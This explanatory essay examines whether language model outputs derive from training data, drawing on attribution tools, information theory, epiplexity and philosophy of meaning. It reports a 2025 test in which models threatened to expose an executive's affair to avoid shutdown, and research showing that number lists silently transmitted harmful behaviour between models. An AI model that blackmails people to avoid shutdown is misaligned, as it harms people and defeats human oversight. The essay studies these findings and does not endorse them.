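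Ai2 hasn't always been consistent about what its tool shows. Liu and colleagues warn that readers should not interpret the matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for what it says. Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior research director at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she found it intuitively plausible. But in announcing its Olmo 3 models, Ai2 said that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why", as quoted by Willison. The tool can't show why a model produced an output, but it can help find training documents from which the model may have learned a phrase. Since *Olmo 3* (2025) came with its full training data, researchers can now also do this for the written reasoning of those models.

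Newer methods search for similar meaning instead of identical words, so they can find training passages that an output paraphrases, but they don't show whether those passages caused the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a built-in search for training passages similar to its output. Its developers did not try to estimate how the output would change if a passage were removed from the training data, because the Hessian calculation was too large.

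*DataDignity* (2026) provides a test for such methods. The researchers trained models further on an invented encyclopedia, so they knew which document each model had learned a fact from. They then added decoy documents on the same topic that lacked the crucial facts. If a method ranks a decoy first, it has matched the topic without identifying the document that contains the fact.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the finished model a little on its own output, once to make the output more likely and once to make it less likely. They then measure which training texts the model predicts better or worse. This should work because, when influence is measured on an output's log-probability, the influence formula gives the same number if the output and the training text swap places. The method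 did better than earlier ones on several measures, but Berdoz and colleagues still call the underlying problem fundamental and open.

### Influence that no reader could see

All these searches assume that an influential text is visibly related to the output. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case where this is false. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, on about 10,000 of these lists. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent.

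They also tried this with a model that had learned to give harmful answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A model trained on these lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10 percent of the time, while models trained on lists from a normal model almost never did.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different parameters. This suggests that the lists don't contain a coded message about owls that any careful reader could find. When researchers instruct a model to love owls, they slightly change the probabilities of everything it writes, including numbers. Training a copy to reproduce those numbers shifts its parameters in a direction that also makes it act like the first model in other ways. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for small training steps when both models start from the same parameters.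 Training a model with different parameters on the same numbers shifts it in some other direction.

The lists clearly influenced the copy's answers by the definition above, since training without them did not change its preference. Neither OLMoTrace nor a search for similar meanings would find a passage about owls in the lists. The copy's preference for owls came from its training data, even though a person who read every line of that data would be unable to explain it.

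### When a source undercuts an output

People often dismiss an output by tracing it to its source, for example by saying that a chatbot claims to have feelings only because people write about theirs. This is sometimes a good argument.

An output supports a hypothesis only if the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is above 1. This ratio is the probability of the output if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the output if the hypothesis is false.

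Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is conscious, or odds of 1 to 9. The model then writes that it has experiences. Its training text is full of people saying such things, so it might write this with a probability of 0.95 if it is conscious and 0.9 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so the statement is very weak evidence of consciousness. It raises the odds to 1.06 to 9, and the chance from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent.

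Now suppose someone had removed every mention of experience from the training text, and the model still began describing its own. If the probability of this were 0.2 for a conscious model and 0.001 for an unconscious one, the ratio would be 200, and the chance that the model is conscious would rise from 10 percent to about 96 percent. The numbers are invented, and the model is hypothetical because it would be extremely hard to clean trillions of tokens this thoroughly. But the example shows how much the contents of the data can matter.

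If developers train a model to say that it isn't conscious, it will probably say so whether or not that is true, so its denial is as uninformative as a claim to be conscious. A model's reports about its inner workings could be better evidence if researchers changed the model's internals in a way that no training text could have predicted and the reports changed to match. That would show that the model has some access to its own states, but not that it is conscious.

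Tracing an output to a source can also make it more credible. If a chatbot's date for the opening of a library comes from the library's own records, we should trust it more, because the records would probably give a different date if the library had opened in a different year. But if the chatbot got the date from a certain web page, finding the same date on that page doesn't confirm it.

### Misbehaviour learned from fiction

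In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, language models played an email assistant at an invented company. When they discovered that an executive planned to shut them down, many threatened to reveal the executive's affair. One explanation is that the models learned this behavior from fiction, since people have spent a century writing stories about machines that turn on their makers.

This explanation weakens the evidence that the model fears being shut down. A model that had merely recognised a familiar plot would also make the threat, so the likelihood ratio may be close to 1. But people who run such tests mostly want to know whether a model would behave like this with access to somebody's real email. A threat in the test is evidence that it would, wherever the model learned the behaviour, and the blackmail would do the same harm even if the model had learned it from a novel.

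The explanation affects when we should expect a model to misbehave. A model that imitates stories may misbehave mainly in situations that resemble them, so a test with an obvious villain and a convenient secret could exaggerate the danger. The model might also misbehave in harmless situations that look like the start of a thriller.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports that older Claude models misbehaved less after training on stories in which AIs behave well, or on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in one test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

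These experiments show that stories can change how a model behaves. They don't prove that other stories caused the bad behaviour, since a remedy can work whatever caused the problem. To find out, someone would have to train a model without stories about murderous computers and see whether it still made threats.

### The forced Navier–Stokes proof

The most public argument about sources in 2026 was over a mathematical proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

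Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results with Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They too had used AI models heavily. One of their results was a blowup with a smooth outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

Buckmaster had been putting drafts of this work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he called it "a bright red flag" when he heard that OpenAI's result was also forced, because he knew of hardly anyone else working that way. He asked OpenAI whether its model had access to his Codex sessions or had trained on them. He said the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

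OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, said the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. This leaves open whether the models were trained on them.

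A day later, OpenAI went further and told the *New York Times* that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. This covers the most important period, because the pair obtained their Euler result on 15 August. But it does not cover Buckmaster's earlier prompts, and he had been working on the project for most of a year.

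The likelihood ratio helps in judging Buckmaster's red flag. If OpenAI had tried only the forced version of the problem, that would be a striking coincidence unless it had learned of the pair's method. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four official versions, two of which involve a force, and that its agents first solved the unforced Euler problem. If so, some agents would have worked on the forced problem even without a leak, and the coincidence is weak evidence of one. OpenAI also says the proofs differ significantly, but Buckmaster disputes that the approaches are different.

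Nobody disputes that the pair's work influenced OpenAI's decision to begin its effort. OpenAI says it started on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Without their work, the company might not have started its agents that week. This influence came through decisions by people at OpenAI, so it would exist even if the model had never trained on any of the pair's drafts.

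The other dispute is about credit for published work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow into a whole that blew up. Their construction used a rough outside force, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth. Scientific American also credits them with the approach the AI used. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

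OpenAI's announcement mentions neither of them. It credits "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers" and recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem. The day after the announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon, complained that the proof did not properly cite the recent work behind its whole approach, and asked why nobody had told the model to review the literature. OpenAI reportedly added references to the paper afterwards.

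Both disputes concern facts that somebody could check. OpenAI could search its training data for Buckmaster's drafts, though finding them would not show that they made the proof more likely. OpenAI's agents had access to a stored copy of the web, so its records may show whether they opened papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Credit does not depend entirely on the answer, because mathematicians are expected to cite important earlier work even if they reached the same ideas independently.

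El Debate's *Los matemáticos, ante la resolución del problema Navier-Stokes* (2026) quotes the president of the Royal Spanish Mathematical Society as saying that AI will always depend on humans, and that in this case the dependence is very obvious. Her general claim would be just as true if Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had never worked on fluids. To defend her claim about this case, she would have to point to particular steps in the proof and the papers they came from.

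## Information implied by the data but not written in it

Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, includes a proof that processing data cannot add information to them. Even when nobody can trace an output to a source, a defender of the strong claim can argue from this theorem that whatever a model writes must already have been in its training data and prompt in some form. This is the most rigorous argument for the third grade of the strong claim, which denies that a model can state any truth the data did not contain. The theorem is correct and applies to language models, but it uses "information" in a technical sense, in which the data can contain a truth that nobody knows.

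### Two limits on processing

The theorem uses mutual information, written I(X;D), which measures in bits how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. An unseen toss of a fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty. If X is the toss and D is a witness's report that is right 90 percent of the time, someone who hears the report still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty on average, so I(X;D) is about 0.53 bits. The data processing inequality is:

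```
if X → D → Y, then I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;D)
```

X is the unknown fact, D is the data and Y is anything produced from the data. The arrows mean that Y depends on X only through D. No analysis of the witness's report can contain more than 0.53 bits about how the coin landed. For a language model, D is the training data and the prompt together, and Y is the output.

A parallel limit uses Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to single objects and needs no probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. It is small for a string of a million zeros, because a short loop prints them. For a million coin flips it is almost certainly about a million bits, because no program does much better than listing them. If *f* is a program that processes *x*, then:

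```
K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c
```

K(f) is the length of the shortest version of the processing program, and *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The bound holds because one way to print f(x) is to run the shortest program for *x* and feed the result into the shortest program for *f*. The constant *c* accounts for the few lines of code that join the two programs.

This second limit hardly restricts a language model. If 15 trillion training tokens carry even one bit each, K(x) is about 15 trillion bits. A book of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most about 1.6 million bits to write down, so the limit allows the model to write any book of that length.

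The data processing inequality does rule out knowledge of facts that are independent of both the training data and the prompt. Suppose a model's training data end in June, and in July somebody alone in a room tosses a coin. The data are independent of the toss, so I(X;D) is zero, and if the prompt contains nothing about the toss, I(X;Y) must be zero as well. The model can then be right only by chance, which happens half the time for one toss and about once in a million for 20 tosses in a row. A larger model or more computing time would not help. The same goes for the contents of a letter that nobody has copied, or the score of a match played after training, unless a search brings the score into the prompt.

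### The factors of 8051

The inequality does not prevent a program from producing an answer that the data determine. For example, 8051 is the product of only one pair of primes, 83 and 97. If someone picks two primes at random and reveals only their product, the product carries all the information about the primes, so a program that outputs them adds no information in Shannon's sense.

But finding the factors of 8051 takes work. Dividing it by each prime in turn succeeds on the 23rd attempt. A shortcut is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

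The only difficulty in factoring a large number is the amount of computation required. If a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, finding them by dividing by each prime in turn would take more than 10²⁹⁰ steps. Much faster methods exist, but no published one would finish in a practical time on existing computers, and a good deal of encryption depends on this. A program that printed the factors would give its user information that the prompt completely determined but that nobody could have read off from it.

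*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) uses a small example to measure the gap between having information and being able to use it. In a version with eight closed boxes, one contains a 1 and the rest contain 0. The row of boxes determines where the 1 is, which is 3 bits of information. A learner that can open only four boxes gets 2 bits on average, because half the time it finds the 1 and gets all 3 bits, and half the time it only narrows the eight possible positions to four and gets 1 bit. Opening more boxes raises the average, up to 3 bits, although the contents of the row never change.

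Zenil and colleagues conclude that the inequality limits what any method can extract from given data, but doesn't help us choose between methods that are all below that limit. Their conclusion is unlikely to reflect a bias toward language models, since the same paper argues that learning to predict tokens does not by itself lead to self-improvement.

One objection is that this understates what the processing requires. The blogger lydianottingham, discussing earlier attempts to define information relative to a computer's abilities, argues that the choice of processing function adds information, since somebody had to learn from data which function to choose. For example, someone who tries every possible key on an encrypted message can't pick out the real text without knowing what the language looks like.

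This is right about the encrypted message, which is why K(f) appears in the second limit. It has less force against factoring, because a program that tries one divisor after another is only a few lines long and works for every number. Even when a model learns its method from training documents, as it probably did for the slope problems, the method can produce answers that are not in those documents.

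### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers encountered the same problem in mathematics. A proof shows that a theorem follows from axioms, so in some sense the axioms already contained the theorem, and it is hard to say what the proof adds.

D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) explain in *The enduring scandal of deduction* how the usual theory of information leads to this problem. On this theory, a statement with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so less probable statements carry more. A statement with a probability of 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one that is certain carries none. If a theorem follows from some axioms, the statement "if the axioms are true, the theorem is true" is certain, so it carries no information. The philosopher Carl Hempel accepted this conclusion in 1945, holding that the theorem of Pythagoras contains nothing objectively new compared with the postulates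 of geometry, though it may be "psychologically new" to someone who had not noticed that it followed.

In 1973 the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called this a scandal of deduction. He wrote that any clever freshman would ask "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?" Such a sense had to exist, or mathematics would be pointless. Turing had made a similar point earlier in his reply to Lovelace.

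Hintikka's solution was to separate depth information from surface information. Deduction never increases depth information, but no program can calculate it in general. A program can calculate surface information, and deduction increases it at steps that introduce new individuals into the argument, much as a geometer adds an extra line to a figure.

D'Agostino and Floridi like the idea of degrees of depth but object that Hintikka's version covers too few arguments. It treats all of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", as uninformative, on the grounds that a mechanical procedure can check any such argument. The standard procedure is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements. Ten statements need 1,024 rows, and a hundred need about 10³⁰, which would take some 40 trillion years to check at a billion rows a second. Faster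 methods exist for many arguments, but most computer scientists believe that none is fast for all. D'Agostino and Floridi find it strange to say that we already have information we could never extract in practice.

D'Agostino and Floridi propose measuring how much a deduction adds by looking at the temporary assumptions it needs. For example, suppose Anna takes the train if the road is icy, and also takes the train if it isn't. To conclude that she takes the train, we first assume that the road is icy and then assume that it isn't, and neither assumption is in the premises. They call this assumed information "virtual information", and they count arguments that need none of it as uninformative. Allowing deeper nesting of assumptions makes it possible to prove more, but takes more and more computation. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) extend the approach to first-order logic, which also covers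 statements about "all" and "some".

The same idea has a practical use in communication. According to IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?*, a sender who knows that the receiver can reason doesn't have to transmit every fact, because the receiver can derive many of them. The value of a message then depends on both what it states and what the receiver can conclude from it.

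### Logical depth

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett defines an object's logical depth as roughly the number of computational steps in its most plausible history. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives a more exact definition. An object has depth *d*, with *s* bits of significance, if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. In other words, making the object quickly requires writing a good part of it into the program.

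A string of zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because the shortest program for it lists its digits, which is also quick. The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can calculate them. A program that listed them would be fast but more than three million bits long. Bennett therefore thinks these digits may be deep, but he notes that nobody has proved it, because a program that is both short and fast might exist.

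Logical depth helps explain what a proof adds. A short program can find a proof of any provable theorem by listing all possible strings, shortest first, until a proof checker accepts one. Given the axioms and the theorem, the shortest proof therefore has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, even if mathematicians needed centuries to find it. But the program could run far longer than the age of the universe. Logical depth measures this running time, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include.

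Bennett also defines depth relative to another object. Two primes chosen at random are shallow by themselves, and so is their 600-digit product. But if factoring is as hard as it seems, the primes are deep relative to the product, because the short programs that compute the primes from the product are slow. A hard proof is probably deep relative to its axioms in the same way.

Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. Computation can therefore create depth, but only by running for a long time, whereas it can barely increase Kolmogorov complexity. In slides for a 2013 talk, *Computation and Civilization*, he uses the phrase "the irony of inscrutability" to describe having information without the computing power to use it.

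Depth has serious limits as a measure of a proof's value. It is possible, with enormous effort, to prove that some objects are deep, but it is never possible to prove that an object is shallow. Depth also measures how much work it takes to produce an object rather than how interesting the object is, so an arbitrary stretch of pi might be deeper than a beautiful theorem. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a measure of how difficult a proof is to find, which a later section describes.

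### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026) applies similar ideas to machine learning. It starts from three results of classical information theory that seem to conflict with experience.

Under the limits above, a deterministic process cannot increase information. Yet AlphaZero, a chess program, started with little more than the rules and learned to play far better than any person by playing against itself.

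In Shannon's theory, the total information in two things is also the same whichever one someone learns first. But after "83 × 97 =", a reader can work out the next number by multiplying, while after "8051 =" the reader has to factor, which is harder. Language models likewise predict English text better from left to right than from right to left.

The third apparent paradox is that a model seems unable to learn more than is contained in the process that generated its training data, because a perfect copy of that process would make the best possible predictions. Finzi and colleagues borrow a counterexample from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then write the clues. A reader who wants to predict the name before the detective reveals it has to solve the crime, which the author never had to do.

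Finzi and colleagues blame all three conflicts on the assumption that whoever receives the data can compute for as long as they like. They replace it with a time limit *T*, and look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within that limit:

```
P* = the program running within time T that minimises
     |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

epiplexity:            S_T(X) = |P*|
time-bounded entropy:  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]
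```

X is the data, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability the program assigns to the data. E is the average over all data sets the source might have produced. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data for someone who already has the program. Epiplexity, a contraction of "epistemic complexity", is the structure an observer with limited time can find in the data. Time-bounded entropy is the part that still looks random to that observer.

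Suppose one program is 1,000 bits long and leaves 500,000 bits of the data unexplained, while another is 20,000 bits long and leaves 400,000. The totals are 501,000 and 420,000 bits. If these are the only candidates, the longer program has the smaller total, so its length, 20,000 bits, is the epiplexity, and the 400,000 unexplained bits are the time-bounded entropy. If the longer program exceeds the time limit, the epiplexity of the same data falls to 1,000 bits.

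Pseudorandom number generators show how far this departs from Shannon's theory. Such a generator might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million binary digits. By Shannon's measure, the digits contain at most 256 bits of information, because the seed determines them. But if the generator is secure, no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell the digits from coin flips without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy of such output is close to the maximum, here a million bits, and that its epiplexity is close to zero, so the computation has produced a great deal of apparent randomness but almost nothing to learn.

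The blogger kothasuhas gives a mathematical example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*. A short program can generate every theorem that the proof-checking language Lean accepts by trying all possible strings. An observer with unlimited time therefore has very little structure to learn from them. An observer with limited time can't use that program and does better with a longer one that stores useful facts and methods, much as a mathematician does.

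### How Finzi and colleagues measure it

No one can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much structure each has absorbed. The simpler method adds up how far a network's error on each new piece of data during training exceeds the final network's error on the same data. If a network averages 5 bits of error per token over a million tokens of training and the final network averages 4, the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is low if the error never falls, as with random data, or if it falls at once, as with a trivial pattern. It is high when the network keeps improving for a long time.

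Finzi and colleagues admit that this method is not rigorous. A more careful method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network and adds up how much their predictions differ during training. It takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order.

One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and only 256 rules exist. The researchers trained networks to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps.

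Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the networks quickly learned to predict the result, so the epiplexity was low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the result looked like noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher. Each rule takes 8 bits to write down, and the automata ran for the same number of steps. The three data sets therefore have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, even though the networks learned very different amounts from them.

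In a follow-up with rule 54, some networks had to predict the final row directly. Up to a point, those with more computing power learned more structure, probably patterns that travel along the row and collide. Other networks could write out the rows in between. With enough computing power, these suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself one step at a time. Networks with too little computing power for this simpler method had to learn more structure from the same data.

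The experiment that bears most directly on the strong claim resembles the toy model in the first section, which counted how often each word followed another. For each example, the researchers made a random table giving the probabilities of the next symbol after each of eight symbols, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. They gave the network the table with some symbols' probabilities removed, followed by the sequence.

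The program that generated the data had the whole table and only had to look up probabilities and draw symbols. To predict the sequence well, the network had to estimate the missing probabilities from the earlier symbols, which the program never did. The networks learned to do this, and their final error matched the theoretical minimum for combining lookup with estimation. Estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the network had all or none of it.

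This experiment is good evidence against the idea that a model can only learn procedures that were used to produce its data. People who write down the results of calculations, diagnoses or chess games often leave out the steps, and a network that learns to predict the results may have to find its own procedure. The experiment doesn't show how often large language models do this with ordinary text, where a cruder guess is often good enough.

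Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves followed by the final position, which a program can work out by playing the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict which moves had led to it. Both formats contained the same information, but the second was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, models trained on either format solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the second were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. The experiment therefore supports the theory on one of the two tasks, and it covered only chess.

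### Criticism of epiplexity

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner finds, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. Their main theorem about how large epiplexity can get is weak. If secure encryption of a certain kind is possible, there are data sources whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, so making the data a thousand times longer might add only a fixed amount. The much larger values for real text are estimates that depend on the networks and training settings the researchers chose. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that both methods of estimation take too much computation to steer a network directly during training.

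*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets and emphasizes how much the measure depends on what the learner already has. A model can learn a lot from a simulated financial crisis if it sees only the price movements. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same price movements can collapse, because little is left to discover.

Finzi and colleagues' claim that computation can create information is about epiplexity, so it doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which is about mutual information. A defender of the strong claim can use Shannon's definition of information and insist that everything a model works out was in the data, but only in the sense that the factors 83 and 97 are in 8051. Being in the data in that sense doesn't limit what a model can discover with enough computation.

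People make a similar mistake about models that train on their own output. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to this case and finds that, without outside input, each round can preserve or lose information about the target but cannot add any. Versions of this argument have become popular. For example, a blog post quoted in a Web Directions essay took an early version of the paper by Zenil and colleagues as mathematical proof that AI cannot improve itself. The revised paper describes its thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem".

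A researcher who blogs as dblalock points out that training on generated text often works well in practice, and suggests that filtering is the reason. In one project, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, and it improved far more when it trained only on solutions that worked. A computer can check a solution just by running it. This replaces a guess with a computed result, though it adds no information about the outside world.

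### Observation and computation

Zenil and colleagues distinguish between a learner getting more out of the data it has, by searching longer or representing the data better, and obtaining new data, by measuring something or doing an experiment. This distinction suggests a way to sort the facts that a model's training data and prompt do not state.

Some facts can be learned only through new observation. If the world could have been different in some respect and still have produced exactly the same data, reasoning from the data cannot reveal how it actually is. July's coin toss is an example. The third grade of the strong claim is correct about such facts, and any model output that states one is a guess.

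Other facts can be worked out from the data by computation alone, because the data allow only one answer. They include the factors of 8051, every theorem that follows from known axioms, and the corrections to the Moon's orbit that Lovelace expected the Analytical Engine to compute. Nothing in information theory prevents a model from stating such facts, although some may require more computation than is feasible.

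With more data, a question that required a new observation can become one that a model can answer by calculation. The model that identified City 50337 could calculate the answer because it had learned enough distances. If it had learned only one, it would have needed another observation. In many cases the data make one answer likely but not certain, and a model can calculate how likely it is but needs further observation to be sure.

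Scientists often need both inference from existing data and new observations. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. The records of Uranus had implied Neptune's approximate position for years before anybody worked it out, but they contained no evidence of its large moon, which William Lassell discovered with a telescope 17 days after Galle found the planet.

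## Whether new sentences have only borrowed meaning

Even if a model's sentence is new and true, it may owe all its meaning to the people who wrote the training text. Evidence that models produce new wording doesn't rule out this sense of "derives", because it concerns what makes the words meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop a careful version of the idea, which they call bibliotechnism, from the Greek words for "book" and "skill". Bibliotechnism holds that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

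### From the photocopier to the language model

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", she means something by it. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic meaning, and stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce it. A printed copy of her page has derivative meaning. It is about Shakespeare because a chain of causes links it to what she wrote, and nobody has to oversee the copying. If a gust of wind blew the page into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copies would still be about Shakespeare.

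A new sentence is harder to explain, because it isn't a copy of an original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that copies single words at random from its training text. Each word keeps its meaning, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. Very rarely, the program will by chance output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they judge that this sentence as a whole means nothing, because nothing in the process connected its words. They compare it to sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence.

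Their next program takes a sentence and replaces each name with another from its data. It might turn the line about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it means something. The new sentence gets its words from earlier uses and its structure from the original sentence.

Lederman and Mahowald propose that, to have derivative meaning, new text has to inherit intelligibility, meaning that somebody could understand it by the conventions of the language. Grammatical structure alone isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. As a rough test, they ask whether a program trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text, and whether one trained on gibberish produces gibberish. Language models pass both parts, so bibliotechnists can say that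 the models' new sentences, including false ones, have derivative meaning.

The toy model in the first section probably doesn't produce meaningful sentences. It chooses each word by looking only at the one before, so in *the dog chased the cheese* nothing links "dog" to "cheese" except the words in between. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that whole sentences from such programs mean anything. A language model could write the same sentence about the cheese and it would have meaning, so on their account meaning depends on how a sentence was produced as well as its wording.

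### Names the training text never used

Lederman and Mahowald then raise what they call the novel reference problem for the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Starlight is presumably Robespierre. If no training text used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, the name can't have inherited its reference from that text.

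In this example the model introduced the name, whereas in the cases of "City 50337" and "snarvel" people chose the new word and gave the model sentences that fixed its meaning. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because the picture did not exist before then.

A bibliotechnist has to find human intentions somewhere else. They could come from the people who rated the model's answers during post-training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also do the task well enough. They could come from the user, who wants the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But if a random word generator happened to produce the same prompt, the name would seem to refer just as well.

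The model's makers are another possible source of meaning. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the display is about that temperature because the thermometer's makers intended it to work that way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's output likewise gets its meaning from its designers' intentions. According to the paper, training uses web posts only as data about word sequences, so names do not pass from writer to model as they do from speaker to speaker. The paper's account of training relies partly on ChatGPT's own description, which is weak evidence.

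Lederman and Mahowald object to the view that the names a model produces get their meaning from its makers' intentions. Two teams could build the same model, one for chatting and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to say that only the first team's model produces meaningful names. But they also hold that identical marks in sand can differ in meaning depending on whether a person or the wind made them, so a defender of the view could accept the odd result.

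They think the most promising answer for bibliotechnists is that readers supply the meaning. In its simplest form, this view also gives meaning to word-like marks left in sand by the wind. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have a better version, which favours interpretations that increase the reader's knowledge. But suppose a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before wet weather. Listeners who interpreted the sound as the English word could learn that rain was coming, but the frog would not be speaking English.

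### Beliefs as good explanations

If models have intentions, the problem disappears. On a standard theory, developed mainly by the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. A model could then have named Robespierre "Marion Starlight" the way a novelist names a character.

Interpretationism, a theory of mind, makes this easier to accept. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett, one of the theory's best-known defenders, as saying that anything whose behaviour this hypothesis predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

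Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out. The hypothesis that an apple wants to reach the ground is easy to use but predicts almost nothing beyond the fall. The hypothesis that a friend wants coffee predicts that the friend will drink some, will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow.

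Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then writes that Lu reads French and holds office hours. A full explanation would involve billions of parameters. We can predict such answers much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor and has general beliefs about professors. If the model invents a claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can use the same hypothesis to predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about everything contradicted each other, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

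None of this implies that models are conscious. Interpretationists attribute beliefs from patterns in behaviour, without requiring feelings, high intelligence or any particular internal mechanism. Many philosophers think fish and spiders have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald are sceptical that models are sentient, and regard the novel reference problem as only some evidence for beliefs and intentions. They also have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who denies that the invented names refer to anything.

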